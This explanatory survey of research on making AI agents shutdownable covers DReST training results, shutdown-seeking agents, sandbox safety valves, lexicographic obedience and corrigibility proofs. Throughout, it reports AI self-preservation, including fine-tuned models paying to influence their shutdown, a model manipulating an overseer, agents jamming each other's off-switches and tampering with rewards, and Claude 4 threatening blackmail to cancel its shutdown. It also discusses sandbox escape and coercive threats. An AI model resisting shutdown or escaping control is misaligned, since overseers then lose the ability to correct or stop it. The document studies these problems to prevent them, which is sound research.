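In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, none of which was a rotation or reflection of a training grid. They used two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Both rely on a running estimate of expected reward, which the changing DReST reward might have disrupted. Each result is an average over five training runs.

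| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were clearly neutral on the new grids, though less so than the earlier agents had been on a familiar one. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.74 for neutrality. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the available coins than the default agents, which surprised the researchers. The default agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

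The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about a grid with two coins and a delay button. A version trained with the default reward chose the long run and the better coin on all 1,000 test questions. The DReST version chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse option. This was only a mild test of generalisation, because the test questions differed from the training questions mainly in the coins' values.

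A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, reports a harder test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 prompts about 40 kinds of task and tested them on 500 prompts about other kinds. Each training prompt offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama 78.9 per cent. After training, the figures were 48.7 and 50.2 per cent, and both models almost always avoided the bad options.

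### Whether the models pay to avoid shutdown

Choosing at random between shorter and longer runs is a step toward shutdownability, but the agent must also refuse to spend resources on making a longer run more likely. Thornley and colleagues expect agents that learn to choose at random to learn this too, because spending resources to shift the odds would be wasteful for them, as it would be for a customer with no preference between ice cream flavours to pay to bias the wheel that picks one.

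For example, suppose an agent faces two situations equally often. In the first, it can choose a long or short run for free, and it picks each half the time. In the second, it can pay to raise the chance of a long run from 0.1 to 0.9, and it always does. Overall, 70 per cent of its runs are long. It could get the same percentage while paying less often, by choosing the long run 70 per cent of the time in the first situation and paying only three quarters of the time in the second. Thornley and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

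The June 2026 experiments tested this prediction with 500 prompts like the legal summary described earlier. In these prompts, influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length. The models had not seen such choices in training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
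| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

This is the most encouraging evidence for the proposal so far. DReST training never rewarded the models for refusing to pay, yet they became much less willing to pay. More random answers would have moved both averages toward 50 per cent, so randomness alone doesn't explain the drop.

But a neutral agent would *never* give something up to influence its shutdown, and these models still did so with a probability of 20 to 30 per cent. By the researchers' definition, a model that chooses at random between doing so and not doing so has no preference between them, so these models don't satisfy the Neutrality condition. If Qwen had ten independent chances to influence its shutdown and took each with a probability of 29.7 per cent, it would take at least one of them 97 per cent of the time. Operators could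 almost remove the problem on these prompts by making the model always give its most likely answer, but the model would then no longer choose at random between trajectory-lengths.

Cullen and colleagues ran three further tests of what the models had learned. Qwen mostly followed the Neutrality condition. It favoured influencing shutdown when that improved the score at every length, was close to indifferent when it left those scores unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it made them worse. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when this improved the score at every length. This mistake is fairly safe, but it suggests that Llama learned something closer to a general aversion to interfering than to neutrality.

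The June version compares each model only with itself before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from DReST and how much from fine-tuning of any kind. The earlier experiment with the smaller Llama did include a version trained with the default reward. When that version could avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer, it did so in 91 per cent of prompts, compared with 47 per cent for the DReST version. But 47 per cent is about what one would expect from a model that had only learned to choose at random.

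All these prompts also state the scores and the chances of shutdown, which a deployed agent would have to estimate. Cullen and colleagues plan to test DReST on agents that carry out computer tasks.

### The coins a neutral agent gives up

The Usefulness score does not measure how many coins an agent collects overall, which users care about. In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or two if it presses a button for a long one. A conventionally trained agent presses the button every time and collects two coins. A DReST agent presses it half the time and collects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on average. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available at the length it chooses.

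If the long run offered 100 coins, the conventional agent would collect 100 and the DReST agent an average of 50.5. The difference grows without limit as the long run offers more coins, but the DReST agent in this example always collects more than half as many as the conventional agent, because it still takes the long run half the time.

The loss can be greater when the agent is uncertain how long it will run. In the earlier example with $1 million at stake, an agent that satisfies the Neutrality condition steals an extra dollar and gives up about 99 per cent of what it could have expected to earn.

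Cullen and colleagues had addressed this point before Thorstad's paper appeared. They agree that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized this number would choose the longer run every time, and would therefore prefer it to the shorter one. That kind of preference might lead a more capable agent to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, since they still invest and plan for the future, and intend to test this claim.

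Their reply explains why they accept the loss but doesn't reduce it. But the operators could often avoid it by deciding how long the agent runs. If they can see that a longer run would bring in 100 coins, they can press the delay button, and a neutral agent will collect all the coins. The loss remains when only the agent knows that more time would be worthwhile, or when the agent has to act before anyone can respond.

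## Agents that prefer shutdown or rank it first

POST removes an agent's preference about when it shuts down, but other designs keep such a preference and are meant to make it harmless. Some make shutdown the agent's goal and put obstacles between the agent and that goal. Others make the agent rank obeying the shutdown button above anything it could achieve at its task.

### Shutdown as the only goal

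In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. The operators make that goal hard to reach and help the agent reach it once it has done useful work. If they fear hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. An agent that can't break the code has to complete the tasks, while one that learns to break it will open the safe and switch itself off instead of using its new skill against people.

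Thornley calls this agent shutdown-seeking. It can meet all six conditions of the First Theorem, and if it does, it will choose Cause whenever it can. It therefore fails the second clause of the shutdown problem by design. The operators have to arrange its surroundings so that doing what they ask is the easiest way to get the button pressed.

Goldstein and Robinson claim that the goal of shutting down is easy to define, for example as computing use below some threshold, and that developers can train it by rewarding the agent each time it presses a button. They expect this to be much easier than training the exact balance between two utility functions that utility indifference needs.

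A shutdown-seeking agent also can't keep working after it succeeds, because it has been shut down. Nor can it wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because an agent that is thinking is still running. By contrast, an agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and still look for ways to become more certain that it has made enough.

Finally, the goal acts as a tripwire. If the agent develops a dangerous ability that gives it access to the button, it shuts itself down, even if no one has detected the ability.

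Training might produce a goal slightly different from shutdown. An agent that cares about pressing the button, rather than about shutdown itself, might disable the button to keep pressing it. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think a desire for permanent shutdown would be safer, but such an agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it back on, because it can't be sure that it will never run again.

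They also concede that the agent may not be corrigible, since it might resist losing its shutdown goal. It might build helpers without that goal in order to finish its work sooner. They reply that it would want safe helpers for the same reasons people want safe AI. This reply is doubtful, because an agent that wants only its own shutdown doesn't care what its helpers do afterwards.

### Threats to force a shutdown

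The main objection is that the agent might do harm to get itself switched off, and people are likely to respond faster to a worse threat. Soares and colleagues gave the risk of such harm as their reason for barring an agent from causing its shutdown button to be pressed.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that operators can make threats a poor route to shutdown. They suggest a "slow shutdown", in which the operators first cut the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing. Suppose the agent values an immediate shutdown at 1, and each hour of delay lowers that value by 1 per cent. If its work takes ten hours, a shutdown earned by working is worth about 0.90. A threat that brings immediate shutdown is worth 1, so the agent makes the threat. If threats instead lead to a slow shutdown lasting 100 hours, a threat is worth only about 0.37, so the agent does its work instead. An agent that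 doesn't mind waiting would need some other deterrent.

The slow shutdown also requires operators who can safely wait. If the agent has arranged for damage to continue until it is off, the safest response may be to give it the shutdown it wants. Goldstein and Robinson point out that people could respond to an attempted takeover by letting the agent shut down. The agent would then have no need to take over, but it could get itself shut down by making a serious enough threat.

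They argue that the objection is decisive only if nobody could design a suitable environment, and that designers would learn from each failure how to improve the next environment. This is reasonable for an image generator that produces disturbing pictures to annoy its users into switching it off, but much less reassuring for an agent whose first successful threat could do lasting harm. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development and deploying agents with other goals, but the deployed agents would then have no tripwire.

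### A safety valve with two sandboxes

Conitzer (2026) develops the tripwire further in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. The AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly and without side effects, and its secondary goal is to help people through a limited interface.

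Any worrying ability should be enough to open the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could create a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained access to the internet could then switch itself off immediately, and one that could manipulate people could get itself switched off just by persuading someone to visit the site. This is a better answer to threats than punishing them, because it gives the AI an easier and harmless way to get shut down.

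Conitzer states an informal theorem about when this would work. Describe an AI's abilities by a list of scores. The theorem assumes that for every dangerous list **c** there is a lower list **a** such that:

1. Any AI with abilities **a** or higher can leave the inner sandbox.
2. Before building an AI with abilities **c**, developers test one whose abilities lie between **a** and **c**.
3. That AI leaves the inner sandbox at once and presses the button.
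4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody builds an AI with abilities **c**. Developers would first test the weaker AI, and they would stop when it shut itself down.

Suppose an AI's hacking ability becomes dangerous at a score of 8, and an AI can break out of the inner sandbox at 5. Developers who test an AI that scores 6 get a warning, but developers whose AIs jump from 4 to 8 do not. Others might respond to the shutdown at 6 by strengthening the sandbox so that their product keeps working. Conitzer presents the theorem mainly to show how many things have to go right for this approach to work.

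The third assumption could fail if earlier training taught the AI to complete every objective, since it might then delay shutdown until it finished its secondary task. Under some decision theories, it would also help similar AIs shut down first, hoping they would do the same for it. And if the AI took years to find a way to shut down, people might depend on it by then. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

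The AI might also spend all its time trying to escape. Conitzer expects that designers can make giving up worthwhile after a short while, but this depends on how strictly the AI ranks shutdown above useful work. If shutdown is worth 1,000 hours of useful work to the AI, another hour spent trying to escape is worthwhile only if it has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If shutdown has absolute priority, any chance above zero is enough.

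### Obedience before any task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* instead gives obedience absolute priority. In its model, a finite bonus for obedience has to grow with the number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, the agent couldn't tell a good result from a poor one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. Each option gets a pair of scores:

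(obedience, task value)

Obedience is 1 if the agent is on or off as the human wants, and 0 otherwise. The agent compares task values only when obedience is equal, so it prefers an outcome with obedience 1 and task value 0 to one with obedience 0 and task value 1,000,000. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no amount of task value can make up for a loss of obedience. The model assumes that the agent knows what the human has asked for.

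An agent that ranks lotteries first by expected obedience and then by expected task value satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not Continuity. It prefers obeying and sorting 10 batches to obeying and sorting none, which it prefers to disobeying and sorting 10. Continuity requires the agent to be indifferent between the second option and some mixture of the first and third. But any chance of disobedience makes the mixture worse than the second option, and without that chance the mixture is just the first option, which is better.

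Giving up Continuity does not avoid Thornley's theorems, because none of them assumes it. Suppose the parcel sorter always shuts down when someone presses the button. Its obedience score is 1 whether or not anyone presses it, so before any press the sorter chooses the action that it expects will let it sort the most batches. In the earlier example, it expects to sort more batches if it tries to prevent a press, so it chooses Prevent.

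The paper's model excludes this case because it takes the human's request as given and leaves out time. Designers could add "don't influence the button" to the top level, but the agent would then violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the designers would have to define manipulation.

### A one-in-a-million press

Absolute priority causes another problem when the agent is uncertain. In the following example, which is not from the paper, there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will press the parcel sorter's button today, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the wire will fail to carry the signal. The agent has three options:

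| Option | Chance of ignoring a press | Batches sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 1 in a billion | 10 |
| Spend the day testing and repairing the wire | 0 | 0 |
| Lock the operators out | 0 | 9 |

The lexical agent locks the operators out, because it can't disobey a request that nobody can make. If the designers prevent this, it spends every day working on the wire as long as there is any chance of a failure. An agent with a finite bonus worth 100 batches would work normally, because removing the risk would be worth only a ten-millionth of a batch.

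In practice, no repair would reduce the risk to exactly zero. Two options would almost never have equal obedience scores, so the task would hardly ever affect the agent's choices. Designers could tell the agent to ignore risks below some threshold, but it might then accept many small risks that add up to a large one.

The paper discusses a similar case, in which a robot that must never kill anyone refuses to drive out for coffee because it might cause an accident. It argues that shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. These advantages make a successful shutdown safer, but they don't determine how much effort the agent should spend on ensuring that shutdown succeeds.

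### Nayebi's five weighted scores

Nayebi also ranks obedience first but uses finite weights. In a version of the off-switch game, the agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

1. **Deference:** 1 for waiting for the human's approval, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
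3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing other things that designers want to preserve, such as the power supply.
5. **Task value:** a number between −B and B.

Call the weights w₁ to w₅. In the worst case, waiting is worth w₁ − w₃ − w₄ − Bw₅. At best, not waiting is worth −w₁ + w₃ + Bw₅. Waiting is therefore always better if

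w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅.

For example, if B is 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, waiting is worth at least −10 and not waiting is worth at most −11. Similar conditions ensure that the agent tells the truth and keeps its impact low. Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single round always waits, even if the human often makes mistakes. The proof assumes that waiting never damages the switch and that the agent can always send a truthful message that has no impact.

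Nayebi calls this order lexicographic, but an agent with finite weights satisfies Continuity and can ignore a one-in-a-billion risk. Finite weights require the designers to know the most the task could be worth. The agent avoids the First Theorem by violating Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, since its scores depend directly on how it treats the switch.

This is like the trained aversion that Thornley discusses, except that it is guaranteed to be strong enough, though not guaranteed to be broad enough. Among truthful messages with no impact, the agent chooses the one with the best expected task result, including the message's effect on the chance of approval. The agent may therefore influence the human's decision by choosing which truths to mention.

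When an agent acts over several rounds, disobeying now might bring rewards later. Nayebi's proof requires the immediate loss from disobeying to outweigh any possible later gain. Raising the weights can ensure this only if the agent values each round less than half as much as the one before, or less than a third in some cases. At one half, a reward ten rounds away counts about a thousandth as much as the same reward now. The guarantee therefore covers very impatient agents, not the patient ones that Thornley's Third Theorem concerns.

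For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, or capping their size. Using the same cap in every round would not fix the proof. If every reward is between −b and b, the agent gains at most 2b now by obeying, while the proof has to allow for a later loss of at least 2b.

Small errors in the learned scores also matter more over more rounds. If each round counts for 0.3 of the one before, the proof multiplies these errors by 1 for a single round and by about 73,000 for ten. New agents are corrigible in this model because Nayebi stipulates that they inherit the same five scores.

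Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns agents that maximise a single reward and can rewrite it. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 and each round counts for 0.9 of the one before. An agent that leaves its reward alone can earn at most 10 in total, but one that fixes its reward at 3 forever earns 30, so an agent that maximises reward will tamper. Nayebi offers the five scores as a way to avoid this result, but their weighted sum is also a single reward, and the safety proofs cover only games in which the agent can't rewrite it.

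### Why no program can check every agent

Someone might hack an agent and replace its utility function, so Nayebi asks whether a program could check any given agent and determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The answer is no, by a reduction to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always gives the right answer for every agent and environment.
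2. Take any computer program P, and build an agent that does nothing but run P. If P stops, the agent disables its off switch.
3. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P stops.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops.
5. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

The same argument applies to almost any behaviour, such as ever printing the word "hello". It rules out a checker that works for every possible agent, but designers may still be able to prove that a particular agent never interferes with its switch. A checker could also return "don't know" in difficult cases.

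Nayebi extends the result to checkers that use oversight methods such as debates between AIs. The formal statement contains a slip that doesn't affect the main result. The proof classifies the problem of confirming that no violation will ever happen, but the statement applies that classification to the opposite problem, detecting an eventual violation. The two problems differ because running an agent for long enough can reveal a violation, but no finite run can show that one will never come.

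Checking a limited number of steps is easier. Nayebi proposes simulating the agent many times and calling it safe if the estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter. But the proposition defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of ten would usually pass, so the proof works only for agents that either always or never violate corrigibility within those steps. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a thousand runs.

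## Which open questions a proof could settle

Some of the remaining questions about shutdown are mathematical, and AI has become good at mathematics. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, on October 6, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. But a claim must be stated exactly before a person or a machine can prove it.

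A question is ready for a prover if every term is defined, the scope and order of the quantifiers are clear, and people know what a proof or a counterexample would look like. The order matters because "every agent has some button it would leave alone" is a much weaker claim than "there is some button that every agent would leave alone". Several of the questions below have short answers once they are stated precisely.

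### (a) Meeting all the 2015 demands

*Is there a utility function U that meets all five demands in the three-step model, for every choice of N, S and the agent's beliefs?*

The model passes the test, and so does the first demand, because S determines what the agent should do after a press. The other four demands lack full definitions. Soares and colleagues prove results about actions that sacrifice some N to change the chance of a press, but they warn that some manipulation doesn't have this form and some innocent actions do. They also ask how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and what it means to maximise N "otherwise".

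On the strictest reading of "otherwise", the answer is no, because the construction example already shows the fourth and fifth demands in conflict.

A looser reading lets S influence the agent before anyone presses the button. Readers of the 2015 paper soon suggested a function of this kind:

- Without a press, U is the value of the agent's second action under N, plus the best value it could have got under S.
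- After a press, U is the value of its second action under S, plus the best value it could have got under N.

The agent still follows N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. But the total is now the same with or without a press, whatever else the agent observes.

| First action | Best N, on average | Best S, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that stops the machines | 9.99 | 3 | 12.99 |
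| Write software that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | −990 |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Build the arm that presses on tails | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The agent writes the safe software and gains nothing from the arm. The general proof is equally short. If a press affects N and S only by changing the agent's second action, the expected total doesn't depend on the chance of a press or on any link between the press and other news.

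This function has two weaknesses. Arbital lists wanting to preserve the button as a separate requirement, and this agent would scrap its button for an extra 0.01 of N unless S gave a low score to futures without one. The proof also fails when the press has consequences of its own. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that gains 1 unit of N if nobody presses the button and loses 1 if somebody does. An agent whose choices never depend on the chance of a press must treat this bet the same way whether a press is certain or impossible, so it either accepts a sure loss or refuses a sure gain. An agent that avoids both mistakes has a reason to influence the button once it has accepted the bet.

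So no function meets every demand, and the remaining question is which failure matters least. Nayebi proves a related result, that no single reward function meets all five demands throughout a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off for a reward of zero, rewrite its own rewards, or reach catastrophic states that its reward function wrongly scores above zero. This leaves open whether one could meet them in a particular environment without those features.

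### (b) POST together with Independence

Neutral agents won't give up anything to shift probability between trajectory-lengths, but they violate Independence. How much of their shutdownability would remain in an agent that satisfied both POST and Independence?

To make this exact, let trajectories have length 1 or 2, and let utilities at each length run from 0 to 1. Suppose that resisting shutdown moves a probability d from length 1 to length 2 and lowers utility by at least k at both lengths. *For each d, how large must k be before some agent that satisfies POST and Independence can reliably allow shutdown in every such case?*

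Suppose an agent has two expected-utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if both functions rank it higher. One function adds 2 to the utility of every length-2 trajectory, and the other subtracts 2. The first ranks every length-2 trajectory above every shorter one and the second does the opposite, so the agent satisfies POST. It also satisfies Independence because mixing in a third lottery never changes how either function ranks the original two.

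The table applies this to Thornley's paperclip example, with three paperclips counting as a utility of 1. The chance of length 2 is 0.1 if the agent allows shutdown and 0.9 if it resists.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With 2 added at length 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| With 2 subtracted at length 2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The functions disagree, so the agent has a preferential gap and may resist at random. A larger penalty for resisting wouldn't help, because the agent prefers to allow shutdown only if the expected utility of doing so is higher by more than 2d, which is 1.6 here, and the difference can never be more than 1.

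An agent that adds and subtracts 1 does better. It still satisfies POST, because the best short trajectory only ties with the worst long one under the first function. Allowing shutdown now has to be better by more than d. If resisting costs k at each length, allowing is better by at least k − d(1 − k), so the agent reliably allows shutdown when

k > 2d / (1 + d).

No agent that satisfies both conditions can improve on this, provided that it also satisfies Transitivity and maximises expected utility among trajectories of the same length. Take d = 0.8, for which the formula gives 8/9, and suppose the options are as follows:

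| | Length 1 | Length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | utility 8/9, probability 0.9 | utility 1, probability 0.1 |
| Resist | utility 0, probability 0.1 | utility 1/9, probability 0.9 |

1. A 0.9 chance of a short trajectory with utility 8/9 is as good as a 0.8 chance of one with utility 1 and a 0.1 chance of one with utility 0.
2. A 0.9 chance of a long trajectory with utility 1/9 is as good as a 0.1 chance of one with utility 1 and a 0.8 chance of one with utility 0.
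3. After these substitutions, both options contain a 0.1 chance of a short trajectory with utility 0 and a 0.1 chance of a long one with utility 1. By Independence, the agent can ignore what they share.
4. What remains is a 0.8 chance of a short trajectory with utility 1 against a 0.8 chance of a long one with utility 0. By POST, the agent has no preference.

The agent may therefore resist even though allowing shutdown is better by 8/9 of the whole scale at both lengths. The same steps work for any d, and the bound also holds for more than two lengths if d is the total probability that resisting shifts between lengths. Neither the bound nor the two-function example comes from Thornley's paper.

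The agent is fairly safe when the shifts in probability are small. It will refuse to move 1 per cent of the probability if it loses more than about 2 per cent of the utility scale by doing so. But if utilities run from 0 to 1,000 rather than 0 to 1, the required loss is 1,000 times as large, and if utilities have no upper limit, no fixed loss is enough. POST would therefore do little to restrain an agent that could always make more paperclips, unless the agent gave up Independence.

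### (c) Avoiding money pumps under uncertainty

*Is there an agent with preferential gaps that, in every finite series of choices and chance events, (i) never ends up with less in every outcome than another available plan would have given it, and (ii) still acts on its gaps after any history?*

Thornley points out in a comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that complete preferences can explain an agent's behaviour in any one series of choices, if we treat every option the agent might have chosen as equally good and better than the rest. A gap shows up only when we compare several series. The second clause of the definition therefore has to depend on whether a single complete ranking fits everything the agent would do in all the series it might face from that point on.

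Petersen's results cover the first clause for agents like the one in (b), which act on a preference only when several utility functions agree. His limit on how far gaps can close does not cover chance events, so the second clause is still open for these agents. A single series of choices and chance events that closes every gap would be a counterexample.

Neutral+ agents fail the first clause, and the proof needs only the earlier example in which the agent chooses between X and Y if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, the agent wants to commit to Y but foresees that it will choose X after tails, so it will give up a tenth of a paperclip to be bound to Y. This leaves it a tenth of a paperclip worse off in every outcome than if it had given up nothing and chosen Y after tails. This pump works because the agent has foresight, whereas the earlier version relied on a second sale that an agent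 with foresight would have refused.

To avoid the fee, the agent would have to be willing to choose Y after tails, which Neutrality forbids.

The agent in (b) avoids sure losses but may resist shutdown even when resisting is expensive. The neutral+ agent won't pay even a small cost to resist, but it can lose money. A prover could look for agents between these two ends of the trade-off by asking how small the possible losses can be for an agent that reliably allows shutdown whenever resisting costs more than a given amount.

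### (d) When a robot defers

This question has a complete answer in the off-switch game with one decision. Let G be the probability that the action is good multiplied by its average value when good, and let B be the probability that it is bad multiplied by its average harm when bad. In the original example, G = 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B = 0.4 × 10 = 4.

*Deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off, for every human whose chance of a wrong decision is never above e, if and only if e is at most the smaller of G and B, divided by G + B.*

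The worst such human errs at rate e on both good and bad actions. She blocks a gain of eG and prevents a loss of (1 − e)B, so deferring to her is at least as good as acting when e(G + B) ≤ B. Deferring is at least as good as switching off when (1 − e)G ≥ eB, which is equivalent to e(G + B) ≤ G. Together, these conditions allow an error rate of up to 40 per cent in the original example and 1.2 per cent in Neth's hotel booking, as before.

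If the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad, the threshold is zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if she isn't, it has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

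Changing the order of the quantifiers gives a much stricter condition. If every robot is to defer to the same human, whatever the robot believes, that human must never make a mistake. Otherwise, a robot that was almost sure it was facing a case she gets wrong would do better to decide for itself.

Richer games have no such formula. Garber and colleagues found sufficient conditions for deference when each side has private information, but not necessary and sufficient ones. A computer could check any one finite game by trying every pair of strategies, and a proof could add a simple test that works for all finite games. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated decisions to future work, and its example assumes that the human and the robot both know what the robot initially believed.

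The question doesn't arise for Nayebi's agent, because it waits for the human's approval regardless of what she knows or how often she errs. But Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent. If the agent proposes actions that lose 2 units on average and the human approves all of them, waiting for her approval still loses 2 units on average. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi assumes that shutdown does no harm on average and that the human switches the agent off whenever she expects that to be better, given what she knows.

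### (e) Passing shutdownability on

*Is there a design such that every agent in every chain of agents built from it is shutdownable?*

*Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal "recursively corrigible" if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible. Because this definition refers to itself, it doesn't settle what happens in an endless chain of agents creating agents. Requiring that no finite chain lead to an incorrigible agent removes the ambiguity.

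Hudson's theorem gives a positive answer only if designers can list the forbidden actions. The argument from the halting problem implies that no program can correctly decide in every case whether an action should be forbidden, but a designer could forbid too much rather than too little. For example, the designer could let the agent run exact copies of itself but no other new programs.

Agents that leave their own shutdown buttons alone can still jam each other's, even if they are exact copies. Suppose two copies of Thornley's neutral paperclip agent, A and B, run separate factories. The operators want to shut B down at noon, after it has made 5 paperclips, but it would make 10 if it ran all day. A can jam B's button, but would make 1 fewer paperclip itself. Since A wants as many paperclips as possible from any source, jamming gains it 4, whatever the length of A's own trajectory. A is neutral,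 so it jams the button. B would do the same for A, so the operators can't shut down either agent.

This happens because POST covers only the agent's own trajectory-length. The natural repair is to remove preferences between trajectories in which *any* agent in the group shuts down at a different time. Thornley notes that conditions like POST could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them, and each pattern of shutdown times could be such a context. Someone would have to check that the proof of Neutrality still works. The patterns would also have to include agents that don't exist yet, so designers would again need to define what counts as building an agent. A single button for the whole group would be simpler, but people couldn't shut down one member and keep the rest.

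### What needs experiment

Three further questions matter at least as much, and no proof will settle them.

**How often is resistance costly?** Thornley's premise that resisting shutdown is costly is precise enough that someone could prove it for a particular simulated factory. His claim that it holds in almost all situations is empirical, and the exceptions depend on where the buttons are and what else the agent could do with the power supply. Researchers could test the claim by giving agents realistic computer tasks, searching for the best plan that interferes with shutdown and the best plan that doesn't, and counting how often the plan that doesn't interfere is at least as good at every trajectory-length and better at one or more.

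**Which preferences does training produce?** A theorem can show what follows if an agent has certain preferences, but not whether training produced them. Thorstad makes this point about the argument from instrumental convergence, which needs assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents will, by default, treat their goals as settled rather than uncertain, which would remove the incentive to defer in (d). It presents this as an empirical claim, not a theorem.

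Nayebi partly connects proof to training by giving an upper bound on the chance of failure in a single round when the agent has learned its five scores imperfectly. But the bound depends on the largest error across all possible histories, and tests can sample only some of them. With the weights in the earlier example, the bound becomes uninformative once the combined score could be wrong by about 0.11 in even one history, on a scale more than 100 points wide.

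Thorstad accepts that experiments show models resisting shutdown in some situations, but not that future systems would resist when continuing a task would be catastrophic. In one test Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Better evidence would come from many kinds of task, including simulated ones in which continuing does serious damage.

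**Does the formal button match a real one?** If shutdown means receiving a specific signal, as Thornley suggests, a proof about it doesn't cover cases where operators cut the power, revoke a password or stop one of several copies. Regular drills would show how far the formal model differs from the real system. In these drills, operators would try to stop a working system by every route they have and record what keeps running.

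Shutdown drills won't settle what counts as interfering with the shutdown button. A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* imagines an AI whose job is to make money for its user. The AI persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI, which earns the user money but also gives them a reason never to switch it off. People would have to decide whether they object to that before anyone could test for it or prove that an agent would never do it.
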